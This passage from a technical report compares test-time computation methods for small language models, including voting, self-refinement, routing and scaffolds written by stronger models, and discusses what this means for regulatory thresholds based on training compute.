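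Comparing methods by their price in dollars can give a similar result. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five cheaper reasoning models with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, counting the price of every call. The cheaper models are not small, but they cost much less per token. On 60 hard maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer. When it wrote three answers and picked one, it solved 52 at 17.6 cents each. Opus solved 57 at 10.3 cents each. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the standard rate, the three-answer method cost 8.8 cents, slightly less than Opus, but it was still less accurate.

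In programming, the best choice was a cheap model without any extra method. DeepSeek solved 99 of 100 problems on its first answer for 1.3 cents each. Opus solved 93 for 2.8 cents each, or 99 after the researchers installed a missing software library.

### Memory, speed and privacy

Multiplying parameters by tokens leaves out several reasons to prefer a small model. A 3B model may fit on a phone that has too little memory for a 7B one. If the data must also stay on the device, a large hosted model isn't an option, and voting with the largest model that fits may be the only way to get a better answer.

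Speed depends on the method as well as the number of tokens. Independent samples can run in parallel if the hardware has enough capacity, but a refiner can't start until the critic has finished.

The estimate also leaves out the tokens a model reads. Mirzaei calculated that a model using best-of-8 reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it writes, because it must read all eight solutions before choosing one. With voting, it reads only 0.22 to 0.37. Counting these tokens therefore makes voting look even better.

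Processing long prompts is particularly slow for agents on a laptop. Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, gave five recent small models ten attempts each at a simple change to a program. Granite 4.2 8B succeeded eight times and Ornith 1.5 9B six times, while the three models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters never succeeded. Granite first had to process about 11,200 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, which took around 36 seconds. It slowed down as the conversation grew, and its ten attempts took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Couch thought the wait would probably rule out regular use even if the model were reliable.

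### A test to run before deployment

Published results vary so much with the task, prompt and model that a trial on one's own data is worth the trouble. It could go as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred real questions with known answers, and measure the accuracy of the model's first answers.
2. Run the loop on all of them. Count how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it damages, and count unreadable answers separately.
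3. Compare the result with a vote that uses the same number of tokens, and with one answer from the next larger model.
4. Check how often the loop changes anything, because it may never run, as with Reflexion on Mirzaei's 1.5B model.
5. Decide what the system should submit if a later step fails.

The last point can matter more than the choice of method. In one test, Yang and colleagues had each model write three programs and then name the best. This scored 8.6 points lower than a single answer, mostly because the models often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first program in those cases turned the loss into a 3.6-point gain without extra computation. On app tasks that required a plan, a step failed in 117 of 160 runs with GPT-OSS-120B and 159 of 160 with MiniMax M2.5, so those results are weak evidence about whether planning helps.

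A few dozen questions are too few. If revision repairs $b$ answers and damages $c$ out of $n$, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If revision corrects 14 wrong answers on a 200-question test but makes 8 right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 7.6. With the same rates on 800 questions, the interval would be a gain of 0.7 to 5.3 points, and we could be fairly confident that revision helped.

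When an output has no single right answer, as with a translation, people should compare the first and revised versions without knowing which is which. A language model can do some of the comparisons, preferably one that had no part in writing or criticising the text.

### Choosing a method

For short answers that a program can compare, voting is the sensible default, since none of the methods Mirzaei tested on small models reliably beat it with the same amount of computation. Yang and colleagues compared voting with letting the model choose an answer, using 292 sets of three maths answers. Voting got 182 right and the model's choice got 186, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting used 12% to 21% less computation because it didn't need an extra call to choose the answer.

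The system should use tests where they exist. The programming problems came with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs. The five models made 500 attempts in total, each with three programs to choose from, and at least one program was right in 457 of them. The models chose a right program in 376 attempts. Choosing the program that passed the most examples raised that to 453 and cost 12% to 49% less. A small model with weaker programs might do less well, but running the examples would still catch many errors that the model would miss.

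Tools that fetch missing information can help small models too, as Qwen3-8B's gains on GAIA showed. Self-review is riskier when an agent's actions change its surroundings. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its work every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 app tasks, compared with 78 without those reviews.

If only one model in a refinement loop can be larger, it is usually better to make it the refiner than the critic. But a large refiner writes a complete answer, so it uses about as much computation as asking the large model directly. The large model's direct answer is therefore the right baseline, and ChatGPT's rewrites of Vicuna's maths answers were much worse than ChatGPT's direct answers.

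Another option is to send only the hard questions to a larger model. The system needs a way to recognise them that takes little computation, and a small model's confidence may be a poor guide. The system could instead check whether several samples disagree, but five samples from the 3B model take twice as much computation as one answer from the 7B model. The same five samples would take about 22% as much as one answer from a 70B model, if its answers were of similar length. Routing would then save computation as long as fewer than 78% of the questions went to the larger model. Where tests are available, a failed test is a better signal, because tests take little computation to run and don't depend on the small model's judgement.

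### A scaffold built by a stronger model

A stronger model can also help by designing the weaker model's scaffold once, in advance. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, with GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so it may not be small.

The tasks were 3,900 questions about what people in a story know, believe or want, including whether a character had noticed a change and what one character thought another believed. The builder, usually a stronger model, received 195 sample questions with answers. It wrote a program that could prompt GPT-5.4-mini in any way or answer questions with ordinary code, and improved the program by trying it on the samples. The researchers then ran the finished program on the full test.

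| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain prompt | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold it built itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of six scaffolds by GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best single scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

All 57 scaffolds improved on the plain prompt. The best one, built by GPT-5.5, corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 correct ones wrong. A stronger builder helped considerably but was not essential, since even GPT-5.4-mini built scaffolds that raised its own score above that of GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt.

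The gains came mostly from scaffolds doing work that GPT-5.4-mini would otherwise have done. Every scaffold forced answers into a readable format, and more than half contained code that solved some questions without the model. Where the researchers could trace how a scaffold produced its answers, accuracy rose with the share that came from code or fixed rules (correlation 0.72). That share was 86% in the best run, and one scaffold that scored 87.9% produced every answer this way. Much of the improvement therefore came from the builder solving problems in code, not from better reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini.

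Scaffolds that required a chain of thought scored only 0.7 points higher than those that didn't. The seven with a separate checking step scored 9.7 points lower than those without one, though weaker builders may have been more likely to add that step. Only three scaffolds used voting.

The plain prompt was also a weak baseline. With it, GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% and 41.2% on the two sets of two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%. A model that does no better than chance may be misreading the question or the answer format, which a better prompt could fix. The 195 sample questions also seem to have been part of the final test, but they make up only 5% of it, too few to explain a gain of this size.

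The stronger target model gained less from scaffolds. With the same five builders, scaffolds added about 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%. They lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, mainly where its score without a scaffold was already high.

Scores also depended on how much the builder reasoned. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% at its highest. Runs with the same builder could differ by as much as 20 points, but scores on the sample questions had a 0.96 correlation with the final results. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one that scores best on the sample questions.

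This approach suits a business that asks a small model the same kind of question thousands of times, because the business pays the builder only once. It would help much less with varied requests that follow no pattern. The best scaffolds made most of their remaining errors on questions about deeply nested beliefs and on guessing people's goals from their actions, where the builders had found fewer rules to turn into code.

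### Whether extra computation closes the gap

The same methods make a model's capability harder to measure. A test with one answer per question overstates the gap between weak and strong models if extra computation helps weak models most, and understates it if extra computation helps strong models most.

In Mirzaei's experiment, voting narrowed the gap between the 7B model and the smaller models. On MATH-500, the 7B model led the 1.5B model by 23.8 points with one answer each and by 18.6 points with voting over 16 answers each. Its lead over the 3B model shrank from 12.2 points to 5.1.

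Long runs with tools can favour newer, stronger models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested up to 12 frontier models released over about a year, raising the limits to between 5 and 100 million tokens per run. Newer models usually scored higher at these limits, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones.

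When the researchers instead split the tokens between ten separate runs, newer models gained less than older ones on all five benchmarks where they tried it. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. (The researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so this result is uncertain.)

Extra computation can narrow or widen the gap between weaker and stronger models, depending on how they use it. Separate attempts can help a weaker model more, if it sometimes succeeds, because it has more failures left to turn into successes. A long run helps a model that can keep making progress, but a weaker model may get stuck no matter how many tokens it has left.

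These scores are also higher than a user would get without a reliable way to check submissions. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had received no feedback and so had no basis for choosing it. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. None of the models was small, so the study doesn't show where a 4B or 8B model would stop improving.

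OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are closer to that size, using 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters for each token. The larger one took about nine times as much computation to train. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared how much each improved when it reasoned for longer. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. Extra reasoning helped it about five times as much as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but helped the smaller model more on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Each estimate rests on only two reasoning settings per model, so the direction of each difference is more reliable than its magnitude.

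### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws and proposals decide which models need oversight by how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, has proposed banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOPs. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that using more computation when models run could undermine such limits. A developer could train a model below the threshold, then give it more computation at run time to compensate or to produce better training data for the next model.

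Ruiloba Portilla finds the first route limited, because gains level off and models with more training score higher at any number of tokens. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training computation needed about 1.6 million tokens for the whole test instead of 111,000. The analysis describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,000. The analysis also compares different models instead of running the same models for longer, and it leaves out repeated sampling, so the trade-off could be quite different for a developer with a good automatic test.

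The second route worries Ruiloba Portilla more, because the cost of generating training data is falling quickly. It matters for small models too, since Qwen2.5-7B learned to combine drafts by training on examples that a larger reasoning model had written, and these add little to the small model's own training computation.

Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to ability. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company had described that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. It now recommends a threshold of $10^{25}$ and says rules should also consider what models can do. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects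 that this threshold could burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Lowering the threshold would cover more models but wouldn't account for what a scaffold adds. GPT-5.4-mini went from 49% to 91% on Qian and colleagues' questions with no further training. An assessment of a model below the threshold should therefore include the tools, tests and scaffolds a determined user could give it, at several levels of spending. It should also consider which other models that user has. With GPT-5.5 as the builder, the average was 87.5%, but someone with only GPT-5.4-mini could expect about 68%.
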